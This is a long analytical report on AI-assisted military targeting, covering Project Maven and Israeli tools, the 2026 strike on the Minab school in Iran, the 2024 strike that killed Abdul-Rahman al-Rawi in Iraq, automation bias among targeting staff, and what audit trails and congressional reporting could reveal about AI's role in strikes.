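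The evidence that the military misidentified the men is much stronger than the evidence about Maven's role. NPR's article doesn't mention Maven, and it describes troops watching the van, which seems to conflict with the claim that people had missed it. Both accounts could be right if the software detected the van first and the troops then followed it.

If that is what happened, the software correctly detected a van on the road, and people then decided within about a minute that it was hostile. A more accurate detector wouldn't have corrected that decision, and this case would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy. Without the alert, the van might have passed unharmed, or the troops might have fired on it anyway when it got closer. A strike that happens only because software found something adds to the total number of strikes, even if the average harm per strike stays the same.

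### Evidence for the claim

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and the Israeli military claims that its tools reduce mistakes. Both claims give a plausible reason to expect less harm, but neither includes a comparison of deaths with and without the software.

Shabibi argues that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This may be slightly too strong about accuracy, since Maven once found the person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Software that can do that might also detect a child near a launcher, if someone has set it up to look for civilians.

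Finding the right person more reliably can increase the harm per strike. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, of 884 air operations that Airwars recorded between 2007 and May 2025. Strikes at night or in the early morning caused especially heavy civilian losses. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, said a target may be easier to find at home during those hours, when his family may be there too. Israel's at-home alerts, as the intelligence officers describe them, would have had the same effect.

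The investigation also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm they may accept. Somalia offers some evidence that such rules matter. In early 2025, more than seven years after Maven arrived there, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave commanders more freedom to order strikes. The US carried out 124 strikes that year, and the previous record was 63, in 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). A US Africa Command spokeswoman confirmed that the increase corresponded to the new directive.

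### Whether precision invites more strikes

Sebastian Ben Daniel argues that even if AI makes each strike more precise, it creates the conditions for vastly more strikes. He says this has happened before, when Israeli bombs became more accurate but killed more people who weren't the intended targets, because precision became an argument for using force more often.

Total civilian deaths can rise while deaths per strike fall, even if no one relaxes the rules. For example, an army that forecasts civilian deaths accurately might forbid strikes expected to kill more than five civilians. It knows of 100 targets where it expects four deaths each and another 100 where it expects eight. It may attack only the first 100, which kills 400 civilians. Better software and smaller bombs then halve every forecast, to two and four. All 200 targets are now within the limit, and attacking them kills 600 civilians,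 an average of three per strike instead of four.

A lawyer who reviewed these strikes one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. Ben Daniel similarly argues that the law of war examines attacks individually, and that this reveals almost nothing about the overall result once an army produces thousands of targets.

His main example is Gaza. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets there in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate was about three times as high. But Israel also seems to have loosened its limits on civilian harm. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike and 500 per day, and that the daily limit was removed after a few days. The army disputes a similar claim in *NAZA*, but if the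 New York Times is right, the army was also accepting more deaths per strike, so Gaza doesn't show the effect of precision alone.

The war in Iran fits Ben Daniel's argument in one respect. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. On his account, at least some of the saved labor went into planning more targets, when it could have gone into checking the same number more carefully. But the list may have been longer because Iran had more military sites worth attacking.

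One argument for AI targeting is that the Israeli army would have fought in a worse way without it. Neustein (2026), in *Global demand for Israel to finish the Gaza war*, defends Lavender as a necessity for a small country that outsiders were pressing to finish quickly while Hamas held more than 240 hostages. She contrasts this with the nearly 20 years the United States spent fighting in Afghanistan. Her argument explains why Israel wanted speed, but fighting faster can still kill more civilians, even when an army needs to do it.

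According to Ben Daniel's article, when the chief of staff explained that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings. If the air force would have done this without a target list, software that directed the bombs at suspected fighters may have saved lives. But the chief of staff treated the lack of approved targets as a limit on what the army could bomb, which suggests that the air force would have held back. If that limit would have held without AI, then AI removed a restraint and probably added to the deaths.

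A cabinet conversation is not enough to establish which was more likely. Ben Daniel has good reason to say that accuracy is not the same as restraint, but his claim that Israel couldn't have killed on this scale without AI is much harder to support, because armies destroyed whole cities long before they had it.

### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers would need to know which strikes used AI, and whether it found an object, scored a person or only summarised reports. The US military has told Airwars that it has "no way of knowing" this for specific strikes. Researchers would also need to know the rules in force, the type of target, the place and time, the weapon and the forecast of civilian harm. Otherwise AI might look safe only because staff used it to find radar stations in the desert and picked out men in apartment blocks without it.

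Researchers would have a good opportunity to measure a targeting tool's effect if an army gave it to some units months before others, under the same rules. They could compare the change in civilian harm in units that had the tool with the change in units still waiting for it. A new president's policy would affect both groups, so it wouldn't distort the result much. The comparison could still mislead if the army gave the tool first to the units with the most dangerous work.

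A comparison also needs enough strikes. If 20 per cent of strikes without AI harm civilians and 10 per cent of strikes with it do, researchers would need about 200 of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If AI only lowered the share to 15 per cent, they would need about 900 of each. The 217 strikes in Shabibi's comparison are too few for either. The war in Iran, with more than 13,000 targets, would provide plenty of cases if the records exist.

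Average deaths are harder to compare because a few strikes can account for most of them. The Pentagon has accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is far more than Airwars' minimum estimate of civilian deaths from 153 strikes in Somalia. A single strike like the one on the school in Minab could cancel out an improvement across hundreds of others. Researchers should therefore publish the whole distribution of deaths per strike, including the strikes that harmed nobody.

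None of this would show how many strikes happened only because of AI. An army could estimate that without carrying out any strikes, by giving two teams of analysts the same archive of old intelligence and only one of them the software. Comparing their target lists would show how many targets the software adds, and later evidence could show which of those were mistakes.

Researchers also can't rely only on a military's own count of the civilians it killed. According to The Intercept (2020), Africa Command maintained in early 2020 that hundreds of air strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, although its internal files for the first half of 2019 listed allegations of at least 18 killed or wounded. The New York Times found that the Pentagon had dismissed many allegations from its other air wars with little evaluation, and the newspaper's reporters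 on the ground found hundreds of uncounted deaths. Airwars' figures may err in the other direction, because they depend on local reports that may have been impossible to check. Researchers could at least compare the two sets of figures, but Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty assessments with reporters in spring 2025.

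## The strike on the school in Minab and the part AI played

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The United States hasn't formally accepted responsibility. But Stewart and Ali of Reuters report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that within days American investigators thought their own forces had probably done it. Shalev (2026) adds in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that no other country in the war fires Tomahawks.

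The fullest account of how the strike happened is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried in September. Bloomberg interviewed officials who had worked on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry and asked not to be named. Many later articles retell this investigation, so they don't independently confirm it.

### How the school stayed on the target list

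The school building once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media. It also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

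American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. In 2019 a US analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them, but in a digital tool that had no link to the database that informs targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a June report in the Los Angeles Times about that database, called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

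Old satellite images seem to have contributed too. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used imagery that was seven years old and didn't show the school. This is puzzling, because the walls and the football pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The imagery may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show the markings. Otherwise, the officials had a picture of a school and didn't recognise it, and a more recent picture might not have helped.

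A naval base is a fixed site, so the compound would have been a deliberate target. Former military leaders told Albergotti that it was probably on a list the US compiled over decades. People would have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have requested a closer review, in which software compares satellite images to detect changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested that review.

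It is also unclear whether Central Command started target vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Vetting might not have helped if the vetters consulted only the same database.

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, negotiations collapsed shortly before the war, leaving staff only days to assess and approve that many targets. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets, which had taken hours in past conflicts, took several minutes with Maven. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

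Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then carried out the usual reviews of the site, and confidence in its military label reportedly stayed high throughout. Five people who trust the same wrong entry provide little more protection than one. If each instead had an independent, even chance of noticing the school, all five would miss it only about 3 times in 100.

### How many people died

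| Who gave the count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, early March | not given | 150 |
| Iranian officials in Geneva, 16 March | not given | 168 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | most of them |
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156 | 120 |
| UN-backed fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |

Stewart and Ali report the ambassador's figure, Business Day (2026) reports the claim that 168 children were killed, and Shalev gives the prosecutor's and the UN mission's counts. The figure of 168 probably began as a total for everyone killed, which some officials or reporters mistook for the number of children. In March a member of the UN mission said it had credible reports supporting Iran's toll, but the mission's later count was lower. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

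In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand said that only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed any death toll. She also asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The school seems to have taught both boys and girls. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that it had 403 pupils and that 73 boys and 47 girls died, along with 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The September counts by Bloomberg and the UN-backed mission also resolve much of her first objection, although the Associated Press noted that there had been no final accounting.

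Accounts of the timing differ as well. Iranian officials described two missiles in quick succession, while a photo caption in the Fox News article puts the strikes about 40 minutes apart. A gap of 40 minutes might have been long enough for someone to see what the first missile had hit and stop the second.

### From blaming AI to blaming the database

Many people suspected AI at first. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had just become public, and US forces had reportedly used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Democrats in Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

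On 18 March Albergotti published a different explanation. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists were at fault. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human staff and because an internet search would have been enough to find the school. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, also told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly flown to coordinates someone had given them, but he had no inside knowledge.

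Sources briefed on the preliminary findings had already told CNN that Central Command drew up the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The June report on the databases explained how the information could have stayed wrong for so long. The agency, which oversees both MIDB and MARS, didn't directly address the flaws and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism.

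After Bloomberg's September investigation, AI was again part of the explanation for the strike. Officials involved in the inquiry said some people at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It isn't clear why they expected this.

A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. But they said it isn't unusual for users of tools like Maven to develop an understanding of them that differs from the contract.

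Palantir's reply may well be right about the software without answering the officials' criticism. If Maven had no function for checking the age of an entry, it didn't malfunction when it accepted this one, and the staff were wrong to expect a warning. A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, and that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but it doesn't show that the check would have caught the error at Minab, particularly if the new functions couldn't access the tool that held the 2019 note.

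### Did AI choose the school?

The school was targeted mainly because people had classified the site as military years earlier. Planners wanted to hit the Revolutionary Guard's naval division early, so an officer sorting the same records in a spreadsheet would probably have picked the site too. Maven did recommend the site as a target, which gives some support to the idea that AI chose the school. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, though accounts of Claude's role in the war differ a good deal. The New Indian Express rightly points out that the reporting doesn't establish that any AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

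Maven's ranking could still have affected when the site was struck. If the site had been much lower on the list, someone might have looked at it again before the strike, or the missiles might have hit an empty building. Testing this would require the ranking and the priorities staff had entered.

### Would it have happened without AI?

People can make this kind of mistake without machine learning. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after intelligence staff had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Their databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

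Albergotti's sources make a good case that the original error was human, but AI software can still contribute to a strike by changing how much checking people do, even if every fact it displays came from a person. Maven reportedly cut the work of preparing target lists to minutes, which made it easier to plan an assault of this size at short notice. Albergotti himself worried that reviewers might not keep up with the number of targets.

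His claim that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake is also weaker than it sounds. Software that compared old and new images, or searched the internet for each address, might have found the school. The AI the staff had didn't find it, apparently because nobody had set it up to run such checks. His article also came out six months before Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, so it can't answer what the officials said later.

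### Did trust in Maven replace a check?

The officials' description fits the kind of automation bias called an error of omission, since staff who expected Maven to flag old data would be less likely to look for it themselves. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 entries on a target list are out of date. If Maven flagged 18 of them, only 2 of the 982 unflagged entries would be out of date. If Maven didn't check dates at all, all 20 would be left among 1,000 unflagged entries. A reviewer who wrongly assumed that Maven was checking would underestimate the chance that an unflagged target is out of date by a factor of about ten.

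Someone looking at the whole list might have become suspicious when no flags appeared, because a working check should have produced about 18. But an analyst with ten files would see no flags about 83 per cent of the time even if the check worked, so she would have little reason to doubt it.

Investigators could conclude that this happened at Minab only if they knew that the people who handled the site trusted Maven to catch old data, that these people would otherwise have checked the site more carefully, and that the check would have found the school. Bloomberg reported only that "some" personnel trusted Maven in this way.

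A decent check probably would have found the school, given its website and playground. But the hurry could explain the poor checking without any misplaced trust in software. Such trust also doesn't explain the one review that definitely didn't happen. Nobody from the civilian-harm team examined the site, because the Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-protection staff and chose not to involve the rest in planning. Officials couldn't say whether that review would have raised questions.

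The evidence so far suggests that an incorrect human record put the school on the target list, and that misplaced trust in Maven probably helped keep it there. This explanation fits the evidence better than the claims that AI chose the school or that it played no part. NDTV describes overreliance on AI as "behind" the tragedy, but Bloomberg reports it as one of several failures, along with old intelligence and rushed planning. The full inquiry might still show that trust in Maven was decisive, or that it hardly affected this target.

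### The UN-backed mission's conclusion

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reported on 17 September 2026 that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. They ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the nearby compound.

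This doesn't mean that anyone knew they were aiming at a school, because accurate missiles and a wrong database entry would produce the same result. The mission objected that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a failure it said "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown* reports that the mission called the school "clearly identifiable".

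Staff have the same duty to verify a target whether they rely on software or a paper file, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how much Maven contributed. The US has a weaker excuse for not checking than it would with a moving target, because the building was on a list compiled over decades and would stay in place while someone checked it. The need to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond might justify striking the base quickly, but it wouldn't justify skipping an internet search, which takes very little time.

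Zand told Fox News that the school was for the children of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and accused Iran of using them as human shields. Even if their parents were officers, the children were civilians, and an attacker would still have had to verify what the building was.

The mission's conclusion isn't legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also lacked the American account. Shalev reports that it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. In Gulf News, a White House spokeswoman dismissed the Human Rights Council as having "accomplished nothing for human rights", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither statement explains how staff verified the target.

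Amnesty International had reached a similar view in March, when it attributed the strike to the US and concluded that American forces had broken the law of war by not taking all feasible precautions.

### The questions from Congress

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar request a few days earlier. On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said.

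The Pentagon hasn't published an answer to either question. Bloomberg's account implies that people had identified the site long before, and that Maven then helped make it a target for the first day. Several people reviewed it, but they seem to have confirmed the database entry without establishing what the building was. If so, an official could truthfully answer yes to the question about human verification without revealing much.

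Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command came closest to an official admission. According to Shalev, he told House members on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. He also promised transparency. President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, told reporters in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he told Fox News that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

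Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three days later, The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg's sources said the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The CNN and Bloomberg reports could both be right if the intelligence review is separate from the investigation that Hegseth announced.

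In October more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran, including those at the school. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that his advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the midterms at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there were "no updates".

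The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The 30 days don't begin as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished. Even once the committee has the report, it wouldn't necessarily become public. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of the findings, and negotiators were still working on a joint version in October.

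By 27 November, more than three weeks after the elections, the Pentagon still hadn't published its conclusions, according to ABC Color. That week a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a civil case in which the victims' families are claiming compensation from the United States.

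## Whether anyone can establish that AI was used in a given strike

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was 20 and studying construction when an American missile killed him in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, on the night of 2 February 2024. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), he had stepped out of his home after hearing a noise overhead and was standing next to a car when the missile destroyed it. His brother Anmar, a nurse, told Airwars that it took two days to gather his remains.

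The strike was one of a wave of US attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down the targets. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* called this the strongest known confirmation that the US military was using such software to identify targets it then hit.

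The military accepts that it killed al-Rawi by mistake. CJTF-OIR's *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024), from the American-led coalition against Islamic State, concluded that two civilians had "more likely than not" died that night near al-Qaim and al-Mayadeen, a town in Syria. Airwars points out that the entry covers both places, so it is unclear where the two died. But in January 2025 a US Air Force general signed a condolence letter to al-Rawi's family that names him. According to Airwars, one Iraqi source had listed him among a militia brigade's dead, while most sources said he belonged to no armed group.

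### Central Command's two answers

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was the source of the error, a Central Command spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

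A search that finds no sign of AI is informative only if it would probably have found one had AI been used. Suppose there was an even chance that AI had helped with this strike. If investigators had records that would reveal its role nine times in ten, finding nothing would lower the chance from 50 per cent to about 9. Without such records, the chance would stay at 50 per cent. The first answer sounds like the result of a real search, but the second suggests that Central Command couldn't have carried one out.

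Read literally, the answers are compatible. Central Command (CENTCOM) might know how its staff chose this target without knowing which strikes Moore had in mind. But it should have been able to narrow those down. On the night of the strikes, it announced that it had hit more than 85 targets (CENTCOM, 2024). Two days later, officials told CNN that 84 of 85 targets were destroyed or damaged (Liebermann and Bertrand, 2024, *The US destroyed or damaged 84 of its 85 targets*). Somebody must have gone through the targets one by one to arrive at 84. The coalition's harm report also gives grid references for the incident, which staff could compare with the target list.

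Perhaps the target wasn't on the list. According to Airwars, an unnamed American official said the US also hit a few "dynamic targets" that appeared as the mission began. Staff might have found one of these without Maven, or Moore might have left them out of her count. This explanation would be reasonable, but Central Command didn't offer it.

Moore's claim is also vague about what the software did. It may have helped staff cut 200 possible sites to 85, which would have influenced the whole list even if people had found every site themselves. Or it may have found some of the targets and had nothing to do with others. The Independent calls al-Rawi the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted air strike, but it is unknown whether AI helped choose the target he was standing near. It is safer to call him the first civilian whom the US admits killing in a wave of strikes that an official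 described as AI-assisted.

Even if it did, the software may not have caused his death. Central Command said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate. If the missile hit a real militia target, the software could have identified it correctly without anyone foreseeing that a student would walk out of his house.

### How AI's contribution disappears

Suppose a detection program marks a rocket launcher in a satellite image on Monday and an analyst accepts the detection. On Tuesday a second analyst adds an intercepted call and gives the site a target number. By Wednesday the planners have a location, a description and a summary of the intelligence. On Friday a pilot receives the coordinates, which would be the same if a person had first noticed the launcher. Someone working backwards from the bomb may trace it only as far as the second analyst, unless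 Tuesday's file refers to Monday's detection.

The people who review civilian deaths don't seem to check whether AI was used. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, including files from the more than 1,000 that The New York Times obtained, and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Many of those files predate Maven's use in the region, which weakens this evidence. For example, CENTCOM's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Allegation 1148* (2022) concerns a strike in July 2017, five months before Maven reached Iraq. The officer who signs the form decides whether the allegation is credible and whether to order an investigation.

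Reviewers sometimes consider the equipment used in a strike. Airwars found that an inquiry into an American strike in Kabul discussed how the surveillance video had obscured civilians and how trees and an overhang had limited the view. Reviewers could likewise ask whether software had labelled the footage.

The Pentagon's rules give reviewers good grounds to ask whether AI was used in a strike. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's new name) *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) summarises a December 2023 instruction that lists six purposes of a harm assessment, one of which is to identify and document the causes of the harm. The instruction requires assessments however sensitive the operation was, and directs the department to archive accurate data about its operations "to the greatest extent practicable".

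Staff first try to match an allegation to a US operation by date, time and place. If they find a match, people who weren't directly involved in the strike gather evidence, such as planning data, drone video and witness accounts. They then judge whether US forces more likely than not harmed civilians. Any traces of AI use would probably be in the planning data, but reviewers can make that judgment without learning who or what proposed the target. The report describes the procedure without mentioning AI.

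Much of the rest is classified. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, notes that Maven's reported role in the strike on the van at Barisha became public only this year, although journalists had already investigated the strike in detail.

Human Rights Watch lists several reasons people can't see how an AI system produced a result. Some are technical, since a neural network doesn't output its reasoning in words. Others are institutional, such as classification and trade secrets, or procedural, such as missing documentation. The obstacles in al-Rawi's case are mostly institutional and procedural. A more explainable detector wouldn't have helped Airwars if nobody had recorded using it.

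### What it means to "use" AI

People who ask whether AI was used in a strike may mean different things. The table lists five degrees of use, from lightest to heaviest.

| Degree of use | What the software does | How it could affect the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Image sorting | Chooses which images analysts look at first | A person finds the target, perhaps sooner |
| Detection | Marks an object in an image | People examine something they might have missed |
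| Joining records | Links the object to calls, names or database entries | The target's identity depends partly on the software |
| Scoring and ranking | Rates people or puts possible targets in order | Staff consider some targets first and may never reach others |
| Nomination | Proposes a target for approval | People review a choice that the software made |

A single strike can involve several of these. A language model that summarises reports doesn't fit neatly into the table, because its effect depends on what it leaves out.

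Moore's account of the February 2024 strikes is consistent with AI being used for sorting or detection. She told Bloomberg that Maven helped find potential targets but didn't verify them or fire at them. In exercises the previous year, Central Command had tried software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon, and she said it "frequently fell short" of people. So heavy use of AI is less likely in al-Rawi's case than in the Iran war two years later.

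Whether AI was used in a strike depends on what counts as use. If sorting images counts, almost every American strike may soon qualify, and a yes will be nearly meaningless. The military could truthfully deny using AI if only nominating targets counts, even in a strike on a vehicle that no person had noticed until software marked it. Central Command's phrase "at any point in the targeting process" seems to cover every degree of use, which makes its first answer a strong claim for an organisation that had no way of knowing whether the strike was one of Moore's.

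To tell whether the software made a difference, investigators would need to know when analysts first listed the target and when the software first marked it. If analysts had listed a weapons depot in 2022 and a detector first marked it in January 2024, the software only confirmed what they knew. If the detector marked it first and analysts opened a file on it the same afternoon, the strike might not have happened without the software.

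### What survivors, the military and Congress can see

People on the ground can establish a good deal about a strike, but not how the attacker chose the target. Airwars collected 33 sources on the bombing of al-Qaim, along with photographs of the damage and munition remnants. A fragment can identify a missile, but targeting software leaves no physical trace at the site. Airwars also found al-Rawi's family online and obtained the condolence letter from them. The letter, which the Independent describes as two lines long, doesn't explain how the strike happened.

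Investigators depend on the military even for basic facts about a strike. The Pentagon's annual report for 2022 mentioned 14 allegations in Iraq and Syria without giving dates or places, according to Airwars, which had submitted 12 of them. Airwars had to ask Central Command which of its cases the report meant, and received a list in May 2024. Researchers who can't tell which incident an entry refers to have little chance of finding out what software was involved.

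The military can see far more, but the records may be spread among an intelligence agency, a targeting cell and the unit that fired. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University who studies military AI, told The Independent that Central Command's answer implied it wasn't keeping a record of its targeting assessments and couldn't trace the intelligence behind a strike. She may be right, or the records may exist but nobody linked them to particular strikes, or the spokesperson's office may have lacked access to them. Missing records would be the most serious problem, because no later inquiry could recover them.

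In 2025, Africa Command reopened its assessment of an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018. The Department of War reports that staff examined the old footage with new methods, interviewed people again, and concluded that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child whose deaths the command had already acknowledged. Maven had arrived in Somalia less than four months before the strike, but the published summary doesn't cover whether it was used. If the footage survived for seven years, some of the targeting records may have too.

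Congress can demand more information than the public can. Section 1057 of a 2018 defence law requires the Pentagon to report each year on the civilians it has killed and injured. The report for 2025 describes three air strikes in Yemen that killed 153 people. For each, it gives the date, the place, the number of casualties and the kinds of evidence that reviewers used, but not how staff found the target. Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still under assessment, and an official told The Intercept (2026) that this backlog "doesn't bode well for the war in Iran". The report covers only 2025, so it doesn't include strikes from that war.

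Lawmakers asked whether Maven had identified the school in Minab and haven't received a public answer. They could require the annual report to state how much AI was used in every strike that harmed civilians. This would be a modest change to an existing document, but the Pentagon could comply only if its staff had recorded the information before anyone complained.

### What suppliers can see

According to The Jerusalem Post, Amazon claims to have no "visibility" into work such as the Israeli army's Rekognition project, and it told The Guardian that it doesn't discuss customers without their consent. So even if Amazon could see more, outsiders might learn nothing from the company.

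Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar admission about Minab in a June interview, saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026). He still thought the Pentagon had obeyed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reasonably objects that he can't know this without knowing how the Pentagon used the model. He may have been relying on official assurances, in which case his statement doesn't independently confirm them.

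On 26 February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively cut it off from government contracts. Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”* reports that the Pentagon had never before applied this label to an American company.

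Anthropic sued in March. By 10 June, a federal judge in California had blocked the Pentagon's effort to cut ties with the company, ruling that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, but an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the blacklisting while the case continued. In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits forbids using Claude to suggest targets that people then approve. The company would struggle to notice if a customer broke the limit on autonomous weapons. An officer might ask a model for the coordinates of the nearest missile battery and read them before deciding whether to fire, while another unit might send the answer to the same question straight to a launcher. The model would receive the same question and produce the same answer in both cases. A supplier could tell the difference only with access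 to the rest of the system, which an army is unlikely to give it during a war.

Suppliers can still provide evidence about the software. They should know which version they delivered and when, what data they trained it on and how it did in tests. If one version of a detector often mistook water tanks for missile launchers, the supplier's test records might show this. But investigators would need the military's records to find out whether analysts used that version for a particular strike.

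### What an audit trail would record

An audit trail records which systems, data and people contributed to a decision, and when. The following invented example shows what one might contain for a strike like the one at al-Qaim.

On 20 January, version 4.2 of a detector gives an object in a two-day-old satellite image a score of 0.81 for "rocket launcher", above the threshold of 0.70. An analyst accepts the detection after 12 seconds. Two days later, another analyst links it to an intercepted call and writes that the caller's identity is uncertain. On 30 January, a third person reviews the file for nine minutes and nominates the site as a target. A commander approves it on 2 February, and the strike report that night carries the same target number as the detection.

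An investigator could learn from this that the image was 15 days old when the missile hit. She could see that the first check was very short and ask the third reviewer whether he had read the note about the caller. If the army had kept the image and version 4.2, she could run the detector again, or show the image to analysts who didn't know its score and ask what they saw. Since developers have revised Maven's algorithms every 90 days, the old version might be gone by the summer unless someone saved it.

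For a language model, the log would also need to include the request, the documents the model retrieved and the text it produced. An investigator can't rely on repeating the request, because the same request can produce different text the next time.

The public doesn't know how much of this Maven records. A system on which people accept or reject AI labels could easily log each click, but the log would be of limited use without the image, the score and a link to the eventual strike. How long the military keeps the log also matters, since Central Command's answers about al-Rawi came two years after his death.

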